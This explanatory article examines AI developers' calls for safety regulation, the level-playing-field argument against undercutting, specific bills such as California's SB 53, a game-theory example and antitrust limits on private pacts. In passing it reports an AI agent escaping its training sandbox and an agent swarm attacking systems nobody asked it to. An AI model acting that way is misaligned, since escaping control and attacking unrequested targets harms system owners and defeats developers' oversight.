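# AI companies' calls for safety regulation and the level-playing-field argument

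## The requests, the undercutting problem and the bills at issue

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have repeatedly asked governments to regulate them. They usually give two reasons. One is that the technology could cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The other is that a careful company will lose business to a careless one unless the law holds both to the same standard. Over the same period, some of these companies have opposed or worked to weaken particular bills that would have regulated them. Observers disagree about how this lobbying relates to the requests for regulation.

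*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI within hours of each other on 30 November 2026. A similar round of appeals in September had led to a voluntary accord at the White House but no new laws.

### Frontier developers, safety costs and undercutting

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer medical questions and draft a contract. Because "most capable" is too vague for a statute, legislators have often set a threshold for computing power, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 ("SB" stands for Senate Bill) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to the California Assembly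 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators. Under the same bill, a "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, including those of its affiliates. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, though this figure is now under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

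These thresholds determine which companies the rules cover. Under SB 53, a company that passes the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million must report serious incidents and publish a short transparency report, and is exempt from the heavier duties. A company below the computing threshold is exempt from all the frontier rules.

A safety cost is the money, delay or lost capability that a developer accepts to make a model safer. The money includes testers' salaries. In a recent example of delay, Anthropic put off the start of training for its next model by six weeks, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in November 2026, according to VandeHei and Allen. Capability is lost when, for example, a model that refuses dangerous questions about viruses also refuses to help some legitimate biologists.

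Undercutting means winning customers, staff or time by skipping safety work that a competitor does. Suppose two developers have equally good models ready in March. One spends two months testing whether its model could help an amateur make a pathogen. The other releases immediately and signs up the large corporate customers who were choosing a supplier that spring. The careful developer has paid for the tests and lost the contracts, and its managers will find the next two-month delay harder to approve. If the law requires both developers to test for two months, both still pay for the tests, but neither gains an advantage from the other's delay. A common rule therefore removes the competitive disadvantage of taking precautions, but only among the companies the law covers and only for the precautions it names.

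In a level-playing-field appeal, a company publicly asks for rules that bind all developers, so that firms that spend on safety do not lose business to firms that don't. Anthropic made such an appeal on 8 September 2025, when it endorsed SB 53. It argued that without the bill, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the bill would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional" (Anthropic, 2025).

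SB 53 equalises what large developers must disclose but leaves them free to spend very different amounts on safety. Each must publish a safety framework, a document on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them, and then follow it. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, developers have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but the bill sets no particular standard. A developer with a thin framework can therefore comply cheaply, while a rival with a strict one has committed itself to expensive work. Having to publish a thin framework may embarrass the first developer into doing more.

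Like the companies, the office of Senator Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, used the phrase "level playing field". Its press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* used it in describing the bill as a way to turn the developers' existing voluntary commitments into law.

### Three requests that are easy to confuse

A company can call for regulation in general terms. VandeHei and Allen quote Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, telling Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation". A company that makes such a statement without specifying a duty, regulator or bill can later support or oppose almost any bill without contradicting itself.

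A call for rules that bind competitors too is more specific, and only this kind of call is a level-playing-field appeal. A company that makes it is asking for a rule that is compulsory, covers the firms that would otherwise undercut it, and is enforced. A voluntary code is not enough, because a firm that finds the code expensive can leave. Observers can therefore check whether any proposal would do what the company says it needs. But no legislature votes on an appeal, so they cannot look up how the company acted when a rule could have become law.

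Support for a named bill can be checked against the bill's text, its date and the legislature's vote, because companies and their trade associations put their positions on file. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, for example, lists Anthropic among the supporters and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, among the opponents.

Even this evidence needs careful reading. A company may stay silent while an association it pays dues to opposes a bill. Bills also change during negotiation. Before the final votes on SB 53, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. A company that opposes a bill in spring and accepts it in autumn may have changed its mind or may be responding to amendments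 that made the bill more acceptable.

A single document can combine these requests. Anthropic's September 2025 statement, for example, backed a specific bill and gave a level playing field as a reason. It is a mistake to treat a company's general call for regulation as proof that it will support the next bill, or its opposition to one bill as proof that the general call was a lie.

### Sincerity and consistency

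The dispute raises separate questions about companies' sincerity and consistency. A company is sincere if it wants the rule it asks for, for the reason it gives. It is consistent if it supports actual bills that contain what it has publicly asked for. A company can be either one without the other, as two invented companies show, so consistency does not establish sincerity.

Executives at Alder, a developer, fear what their own models may soon be able to do, and they publicly call for compulsory audits by outside experts. When a state legislature takes up a bill that would require those same audits, Alder lobbies against it. Its executives want a federal regulator and believe that Congress will lose interest once a few states have acted. Alder sincerely wants the audits for the reason it gives, but it is inconsistent because it opposed a bill containing its own proposal.

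Birch asks for the same audits, in the same language of public safety, and supports every bill that includes them. Its executives do not think the audits will make anyone safer. They support them for the selfish reason that audits burden smaller competitors more. By their calculation, an audit costs about $20 million a year, which is 0.2 percent of Birch's $10 billion revenue but 10 percent of a competitor's $200 million revenue.

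Outsiders can observe a company's consistency fairly directly, but they have to infer its sincerity. A company gives better evidence of its motives when it accepts safety burdens that no law requires, or supports a rule that would hurt it more than its rivals, than when it endorses a rule that would burden it little. Anthropic itself noted that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Its endorsement is therefore equally consistent with wanting laggards held to a decent standard and with having found an easy way to look responsible.

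A single inconsistency does not settle the matter, but repeated ones are stronger evidence. Alder's explanation for opposing one state bill is believable. Few people would still believe it if Alder then opposed the federal bill it said it was waiting for. Inconsistency is also hard to interpret because a large company's safety researchers, lobbyists and investors may want different things from the same bill.

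A company's motive may matter less to a legislator than the text of a bill, because a given audit rule has the same effects whether Alder or Birch asked for it. But motive is important while the details are still open, because Birch, unlike Alder, has a reason to press for an expensive audit that small competitors must also buy.

### Some terms from law and politics

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. State law can override local law in the same way, as SB 53 does with new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to the bill summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Federal preemption can set a floor, which lets states require more than the federal minimum, or a ceiling, which forbids them to. A draft that two members of Congress circulated in June 2026 would have set a temporary ceiling. It would have blocked states from regulating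 AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A company that asks for "one national standard" could mean either a floor or a ceiling. Both can bind its competitors, but a ceiling also frees the company from any stricter duty that a state has imposed or might impose.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, criticized Amodei's latest proposals as regulatory capture. He argued that they would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and smaller firms cannot.

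A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates. A company or its executives can use one to reward or punish the legislators behind a bill without taking a public position on the bill.

### The measures

Most of the evidence comes from seven measures. The oldest is the EU's AI Act, which covers many uses of AI and sets separate duties for general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, the European Commission states, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

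In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which, The Hill reported, would have required safety testing of powerful models before their public release. He objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Exactly a year later, he signed the much narrower SB 53 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

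Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and in March 2026 signed the amended text, which closely follows California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Accounts of the act differ because of these two signing dates. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois went further with its SB 315, becoming the first state to require a yearly independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the framework and audit duties from January 2028.

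At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act would combine audits and incident reports with a uniform national standard, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to House committees and lists no vote. Six AI companies signed the White House Accord with President Trump (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

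| Measure | Date | Main requirement | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for the most advanced models) | 1 August 2024 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force; AI Office can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | 29 September 2024 | Test powerful models for safety before release | Governor vetoed it |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | Law, in effect since 1 January 2026 |
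| New York RAISE Act | 27 March 2026 (final text) | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Law, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | Safety framework plus a yearly independent audit | Law, takes effect 1 January 2027; audit duty starts 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026 | Risk framework, independent audits and incident reports under one national standard | Introduced in the House; not enacted |
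| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Six companies signed; voluntary |

Of the seven, then, only the EU AI Act and SB 53 already place enforceable duties on frontier developers.

There are three competing explanations for the companies' behaviour, and different ones may fit different companies. The most favourable is that the companies sincerely want common rules because they fear what the technology could do and cannot keep paying safety costs that their rivals avoid. A more suspicious explanation is that large developers ask for rules to raise their rivals' costs, since the same burden is harder for a smaller competitor to bear. A third is that the companies support regulation in the abstract but stop supporting it when a legislature is considering an actual bill.

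## The companies' case for common rules

AI companies that fear their own models argue that taking more care voluntarily is not enough, because it is expensive for the firm that does it and does not protect anyone from firms that don't.

The companies' case depends first on the claim that careful development reduces the risk of disaster. In November 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this risk depends on what developers do and is not fixed. He wrote that whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends, in his view, on how carefully its developer trains it, monitors what it is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, a rule that makes developers more careful makes everyone safer, whereas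 it would only cost money if the risk were fixed.

A developer that takes precautions can also lose ground to its competitors. OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

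A careful company can still be harmed by other companies' accidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded Part 2, Amodei (2026) discussed an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would hurt Anthropic and its customers no matter which company had trained the agents.

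Some companies may follow a rival's good example, but a single company that doesn't can still cause an accident or take business from the others. Amodei therefore concluded in Part 2 that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", a line that VandeHei and Allen quote.

### A worked example

The following example is illustrative and its numbers are invented. Suppose there are only two labs, A and B, and each earns 10. Being careful costs a lab 2. If one lab is careful and the other is careless, the careful lab also loses 3 in sales to its rival. Each careless lab creates a risk of accidents with an expected cost of 4 to itself and another 4 to the other lab. (An expected cost is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 10 percent chance of losing 40 counts as 4.)

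| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A keeps 8, B keeps 8 | A keeps 1, B keeps 9 |
| A is careless | A keeps 9, B keeps 1 | A keeps 2, B keeps 2 |

When both labs are careful, each earns 10, pays 2 for care and keeps 8. When both are careless, each loses 4 to its own accidents and 4 to its rival's, and keeps 2. When only A is careful, it pays 2 for care, loses 3 in sales and 4 to B's accidents, and keeps 1. B earns 10, gains 3 in sales, loses 4 to its own accidents and keeps 9.

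If B is careful, A keeps 8 by being careful and 9 by being careless. If B is careless, A keeps 1 by being careful and 2 by being careless. A keeps 1 more by being careless, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both labs end up careless with 2 each, although each would have kept 8 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Any fine above 1 for carelessness makes being careful the better choice. With a fine of 1.5, a lab that is careless while its rival is careful keeps 7.5, instead of the 8 it would have kept by being careful. Both labs then choose to be careful, and neither pays the fine.

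The law is necessary here because the labs can undercut each other. A lab that drops its precautions saves 2, gains 3 in sales, and takes on an extra accident cost of 4, so it comes out ahead by 1. Without the gain in sales, it would save 2 and lose 4, so the expense of safety work alone would not stop either lab from being careful, even with no law.

The accident cost matters just as much. If it is zero, two careless labs keep 10 each and two careful labs keep 8 each, so a rule that forced both to be careful would leave each of them 2 worse off. A company that is indifferent to accidents, perhaps because it thinks them unlikely or expects others to bear the losses, would need another motive to ask for the rule, such as the hope that it would hurt a rival more.

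We can calculate how large the loss from accidents must be for a selfish lab to want the rule. Let L be the loss that each careless lab imposes on itself and on its rival.

- Dropping its precautions gains a lab 2 + 3 − L, or 5 − L, so carelessness tempts it whenever L is below 5.
- Two careful labs keep 8 each and two careless labs keep 10 − 2L each, so both labs prefer the rule whenever L is above 1.

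A selfish lab therefore has reason to make the level-playing-field appeal only when L is between 1 and 5. It doesn't want the rule when L is below 1, and when L is above 5, fear of its own accidents is enough to keep it careful without one.

That upper limit is awkward for executives who talk about catastrophe, because a company that believes its next model could ruin it has reason to hold the model back whatever its rivals do. One possible explanation for why companies don't hold back is that most of the victims would be outsiders. A company can't lose more than it owns, so L may be modest for the company even when the public's loss is enormous. Another is that the risks from each lab may not simply add together as they do in the example. If one careless lab is enough to cause the catastrophe, a second adds little to the danger, so a lab that expects its rival to be careless has less reason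 to hold back.

The labs in the example want the rule because it makes each of them richer by 6, not out of public spirit, and they are sincere if they say they want it. The table omits the public's losses. A legislature that counted them might want the rule even where L is below 1 and both labs oppose it.

### From licences to limits on speed

The companies' early requests relied much less on the argument about undercutting. In May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI models above some level of capability, with the power to take the licence away from a developer that broke its safety standards. His main argument was the harm the technology could do if it went wrong, and he did not want the rules to slow down smaller companies.

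Amodei appeared before the same subcommittee that July. He compared future models to cars and aeroplanes, and said developers should have to put new models through rigorous safety tests, including tests by outsiders, before releasing them to the public. He too was mainly concerned about danger, and warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out a large biological attack.

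Microsoft went furthest in its 2023 blueprint. The company wanted a new regulator to license both the deployment of powerful models and the data centres that train them. Developers would notify the government before large training runs and publish yearly transparency reports. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, would have "safety brakes" to disengage a misbehaving system. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) still used the blueprint as its source for Microsoft's position.

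These were calls for regulation more than appeals for a level playing field. But licensing would have given careful developers the common rules they later said they needed, since no competitor above the threshold could have released a model without a licence.

Anthropic made undercutting central to its argument when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, although it was asking for much less. It praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it disliked in SB 1047. Anthropic feared that competition would make developers less careful and less open, but it also observed that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted practices similar to its own "while vigorously competing at the frontier". Competition had evidently not ended voluntary disclosure by then, and Anthropic gave no example of a developer that had already cut back. It predicted that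 the pressure to do so would grow as models became more powerful. That prediction is a reasonable basis for a law, since a legislature that waits for cutbacks may act too late, but it is weaker evidence than a record of cutbacks would be.

Anthropic also warned that some powerful models might fall below the bill's computing threshold. By Anthropic's reasoning, the developer of such a model could undercut the companies that the law covered.

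Amodei put the argument more strongly in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the commercial race would keep intensifying and make it harder for companies to focus on the danger that AI systems might act against human wishes. He saw legislation as the only solution. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

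Five months later he returned to arguing from danger. In June 2026, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed that the government regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified outsider would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research that could make the other three worse

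The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of those areas. Amodei wanted safeguards against political favouritism in how it used that power.

Amodei also explained why he had not asked for this sooner. Regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about a new technology, and by the time they have it, the technology may be too entrenched to control easily. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had therefore settled on transparency first. He thought that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced that spring, had removed the uncertainty. This account doesn't quite fit the record, because he had already recommended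 compulsory testing to the Senate in July 2023. But the reasoning is coherent, and it doesn't depend on competition, just as passengers would want the government to test aircraft even if there were only one manufacturer.

OpenAI made a similar request on 9 September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for mandatory national rules before it adjourned. He argued that AI was starting to speed up AI research and that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. He wanted common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents. Developers would also have to monitor their models for misalignment, which he defined as a model pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries. He endorsed four California bills as well.

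Lehane complained that frontier developers largely set their own rules, and called for democratically accountable standards to replace this "fragmented system of private governance". That was as close as he came to arguing that a careful developer would lose business to a careless one. Elsewhere, OpenAI has linked shared safety standards to competition, writing that they are important especially because the incentives of commercial and national competition are hard to escape.

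Lehane asked governments to establish "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, but he did not propose that a regulator should approve each release. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) lists compulsory alignment evaluations before deployment among his requests. But Lehane's own text describes that evaluation as a step OpenAI had introduced for its model Astra, before wider use of the model inside the company.

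Lehane also wanted the rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and to exempt startups. This makes sense if only those laboratories can cause a catastrophe or take one another's customers. Yet he predicted in the same post that dangerous capabilities would spread beyond them, and that models from around the world, including open ones that anyone can download, would increasingly approach the current frontier. If that happened, a rule limited to a handful of companies would miss some dangerous models and leave those companies competing with rivals it didn't cover. Lehane seems to have anticipated this difficulty, since he tied obligations to a model's capabilities and wanted a framework that could evolve.

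Three days later, Amodei brought the arguments from danger and competition together in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the risks worse. He asked for more than tests this time: companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks.
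2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to make other frontier companies match it. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". VandeHei and Allen report that Altman agreed with the essay within hours, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed its direction.

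The undercutting argument applies more strongly to slowing research than to testing models. A company that spends two months testing a finished model loses two months of sales. If AI models do much of the work of building their successors, as Amodei believes they are starting to, a company that slows its research also leaves its rivals with a better model for building the next one, and their lead may grow with each generation. One proposal in Part 2 would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Few companies would accept such a wait while their competitors carried on.

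Some of Anthropic's critics accept this account of the incentives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and called the existing contest for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He objected to letting Amodei, or the industry, decide the pace. He also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public. A speed limit that applied equally to all companies would tend to preserve their order.

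On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published Part 2, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's memo *People must remain in control of the future*. They credited competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. But they wanted the laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) could exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin reports that they justified shared rules by saying that cautious labs would otherwise fall behind, which is the undercutting argument again.

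Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the common measure of capability. Perplexity is a score of how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. The advantage of this measure is that every laboratory can calculate it. But Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Their proposal is like the rule in the worked example without the fine, so each lab would still do better by ignoring it.

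### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei has long argued that competition can also make companies safer. He calls this the "Race to the Top", and it was part of his reason for founding Anthropic. A company that wants to be safe builds frontier models, shows that responsible practices are compatible with commercial success, and so pressures its competitors to copy them. He stresses that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

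In Part 2, Amodei describes how this works in hiring. Many of Anthropic's hires join because of some responsible practice. When they accept the job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down what the practice was. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Published safety research also helps, because competitors can adopt it.

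This appears to weaken the case for a law. If market forces already reward a careful company and lead its rivals to take more care, the company has less to fear from being undercut. In the worked example, suppose that a careful lab attracts engineers away from a careless one, and that their work is worth 1.5. A lab that is careless while its rival is careful now keeps 7.5 instead of 9, so it would rather be careful and keep 8. A lab that is careful while its rival is careless now keeps 2.5, and would keep only 2 if it were careless too. Any such reward above 1 has the same effect as a fine above 1, without a law.

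Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and the Race to the Top a powerful way to counteract it. He thinks AI progress has sped up, which makes the trade-offs sharper and leaves less time for good practices to spread. He also admits a difficulty in his own strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but taking the lead speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall, but concedes that the company has made many mistakes.

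The two positions are compatible if the market rewards some kinds of care and not others. Engineers and customers can reward a practice only if they can see it and care about it. Outsiders can easily see a published safety framework, but it is much harder for them to tell whether a company ended a test early because the launch date was close. And customers who want the most capable model have little reason to reward a supplier for making them wait. By this reasoning, the Race to the Top should work best for practices that are visible and inexpensive, and the case for a law should be strongest for practices that are expensive or hidden, such as slowing down research, which is expensive and, without inspectors, largely hidden.

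A disclosure law would also support the Race to the Top, because engineers and customers could compare what companies disclose. Amodei's first step, the use of outside evaluators, can be read the same way. Anthropic adopted the practice first, and he asked governments to require it of everyone else. Less than three weeks after his September essay, the companies that signed the White House Accord endorsed similar steps, as his theory would predict. However, they did so under the president's scrutiny and after a summer of alarming incidents, so it is hard to know how much Anthropic's example influenced them.

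The evidence for the Race to the Top is thin overall. Amodei's account of recruitment is one executive's experience, and he has an interest in the conclusion. A competitor that becomes "more interested" in a practice may still not adopt it. A list of practices showing when each company adopted them and what it spent or gave up to do so would be more persuasive.

### Why a private agreement is a poor substitute

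The two labs in the example could in principle do without legislation by signing a contract in which each promised to be careful and to pay the other more than 1 if it broke the promise. But in the United States, antitrust law is an obstacle to the agreements that would matter most.

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without considering whether they did any good. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Violators can face criminal prosecution, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

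Much cooperation on safety is probably lawful. Companies can generally publish research, develop common tests and warn each other about security flaws, provided they don't use their meetings to discuss prices or launch plans. An agreement that nobody will release a better model before June is legally much riskier. It looks like an agreement to limit output, since the companies would be agreeing not to compete and customers would get a better product later as a result.

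Public safety is not a reliable defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. It argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work, which is very close to the undercutting argument. The Supreme Court rejected the society's defence, holding that the Sherman Act does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful, even in work that affects public safety.

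AI companies that believe competition is dangerous can lobby Congress together for common rules. Since 1961, the Supreme Court has generally protected companies from antitrust liability for joint lobbying, even when the law they want would restrict competition. Anthropic and OpenAI would run a serious legal risk if they agreed between themselves to wait 90 days between models, but they can jointly ask Congress to make every developer wait 90 days.

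Amodei seems to have had this problem in mind when he wrote that some useful forms of coordination on pace are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A president's approval does not by itself suspend the Sherman Act, but Congress can pass an exemption from it. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence for certain voluntary agreements that they make under government supervision.

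Even if Congress passed an exemption, a company could stay out of a private agreement and take the signatories' customers. The signatories would also have to detect cheating among themselves. Repeated dealings might deter it. In the example, a lab that cheats gains 1 this year, but if its rival responds by abandoning care for good, each keeps 2 a year afterwards instead of 8. The threat of losing 6 every year should deter a patient lab from cheating, but only if the rival would find out and there are later years in which to lose. A company that expects this year's lead to decide the whole contest may still cheat, because it expects to gain more than 1.

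Some private coordination is going ahead anyway. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support", beginning with how companies monitor their models. Coordinating on monitoring carries relatively little antitrust risk. The shared ceiling on capability that Altman and Brockman proposed in November would carry much more if the laboratories adopted it by themselves. Karpf's complaint that AI companies should not police themselves also applies more strongly to a private pact than to a statute, because voters can at least influence a statute through the people they elect.

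### What five companies wanted by late 2026

"Common rules" can mean very different things, as Pielemeier and colleagues found when they compared the main policy statements of five companies in November 2026. They identified whether to slow or stop frontier development as the most consequential disagreement. The table is based on their analysis. Microsoft's entries come mostly from its 2023 blueprint, so they may not reflect everything the company wants now.

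| Company | Before a model's release | Outside checks | States and other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test a model and block its release | Independent assessors, with random assignment to help keep them independent | Federal law should override state law only if it is at least as strict as Anthropic's proposal; possible treaty with China |
| OpenAI | An existing federal centre would become the main testing body; no position on whether it could stop a release | Independent audits in every state law | State laws lead up to a national standard |
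| Google | Developers would certify their own models to a new body that the industry funds | Yearly audits by established firms | No explicit position on preemption |
| Microsoft | A regulator would license models and data centres | Testing as part of the licence | Criticises the current patchwork of rules |
| Meta | No review before release; the government would get access during training | No mention of audits | Cooperation with the US government; no position on international cooperation |

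Anthropic's and Microsoft's proposals would do the most to stop undercutting, because both would let a public authority keep a careless company's model off the market. Being barred from releasing a model that is ready to sell is likely to hurt a company far more than a fine.

Google proposed a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO) that the industry would fund and the government would supervise. The United States already polices stockbrokers in roughly this way. Before releasing a model that was "significantly more capable", a developer would certify to FARO that it had met the requirements. The government would have no general power to block the release. Auditors would visit once a year and would at first mainly check whether the company had followed its own stated process.

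This would do less to level the playing field than the body's name suggests. As under SB 53, a company could comply cheaply by faithfully following an undemanding process. Google's design does have advantages. An organization with industry money could afford to hire people who understand the technology, and a developer would not have to fear an official blocking its model for political reasons. How well it worked would depend on what developers had to certify and the penalty for certifying it falsely.

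OpenAI's position was changing when Pielemeier and colleagues wrote. They described the company as more cautious than Anthropic about pacing, and noted that it had not said whether the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the existing federal testing centre, should be able to halt a release. Four weeks later, Altman and Brockman called for thresholds that no laboratory should cross without proof of its safeguards, but they still did not say who could stop a laboratory that crossed one.

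Meta is the exception among the five. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected reviewing models before release. He proposed that companies instead provide the government with models and technical staff during training, so that officials could learn about upcoming models without delaying their release. He warned that a delay of "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead.

Zuckerberg also argued that companies would be undercut, but by rivals in other countries. If one lab in the worked example were American and the other Chinese, an American fine would apply only to the American lab. The fine would make that lab careful and leave it with 1, while its rival kept 9. A national law solves the problem only if it covers the competitors that matter, or if they are too far behind to take much business during the delay.

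Amodei shares some of this worry. He opposes a complete halt to AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states would then build the technology first. He proposes seeking an agreement with China on safety while keeping the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. The controls are meant to keep American companies far enough ahead that they can slow down without losing their lead. He and Zuckerberg disagree about whether the lead is in fact large enough for that, and the answer could change within months.

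## The case that safety rules would burden rivals

A rule that binds every developer can still cost some much more than others, and many critics think this is why large companies ask for it. In their view, a large developer that calls for compulsory audits is accepting an expense it can easily afford so that smaller competitors will have to pay it too.

### Stigler, raised costs and bootleggers

The suspicion that companies seek regulation to burden their rivals is much older than AI. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek out regulation because governments can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping new firms out of the market. He concluded that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). Dickinson, a law professor, thinks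 laws written for a particular technology are especially prone to this, because a few large companies each stand to gain or lose a lot of money from them and so hire lobbyists and supply experts. The costs of a bad law are spread thinly across millions of people, few of whom will write to a legislator about it.

Stigler's theory doesn't fully explain why a company would want a rule that costs it money. *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a 1983 paper by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, offers an explanation. A company can profit from a burden on itself if the burden on its competitors is heavier. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large firm's cost of serving each customer and $4 to a small firm's. If the small firms raise their prices by $3, the large firm can do the same and earn $2 more per customer, even if none of its rivals go out of business.

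The economist Bruce Yandle added a political story in the same year. Baptists in the American South campaigned for laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited from these laws because their legal competitors had to close that day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, so the bootleggers hardly needed to argue for them in public. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the story to AI. He cast people who fear the technology as the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit from less competition as the bootleggers.

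Yandle's Baptists were sincere, so his theory is hard to refute by vouching for someone's character. Amodei could believe what he writes about biological weapons while Anthropic's investors quietly welcome the effect of safety rules on its competitors.

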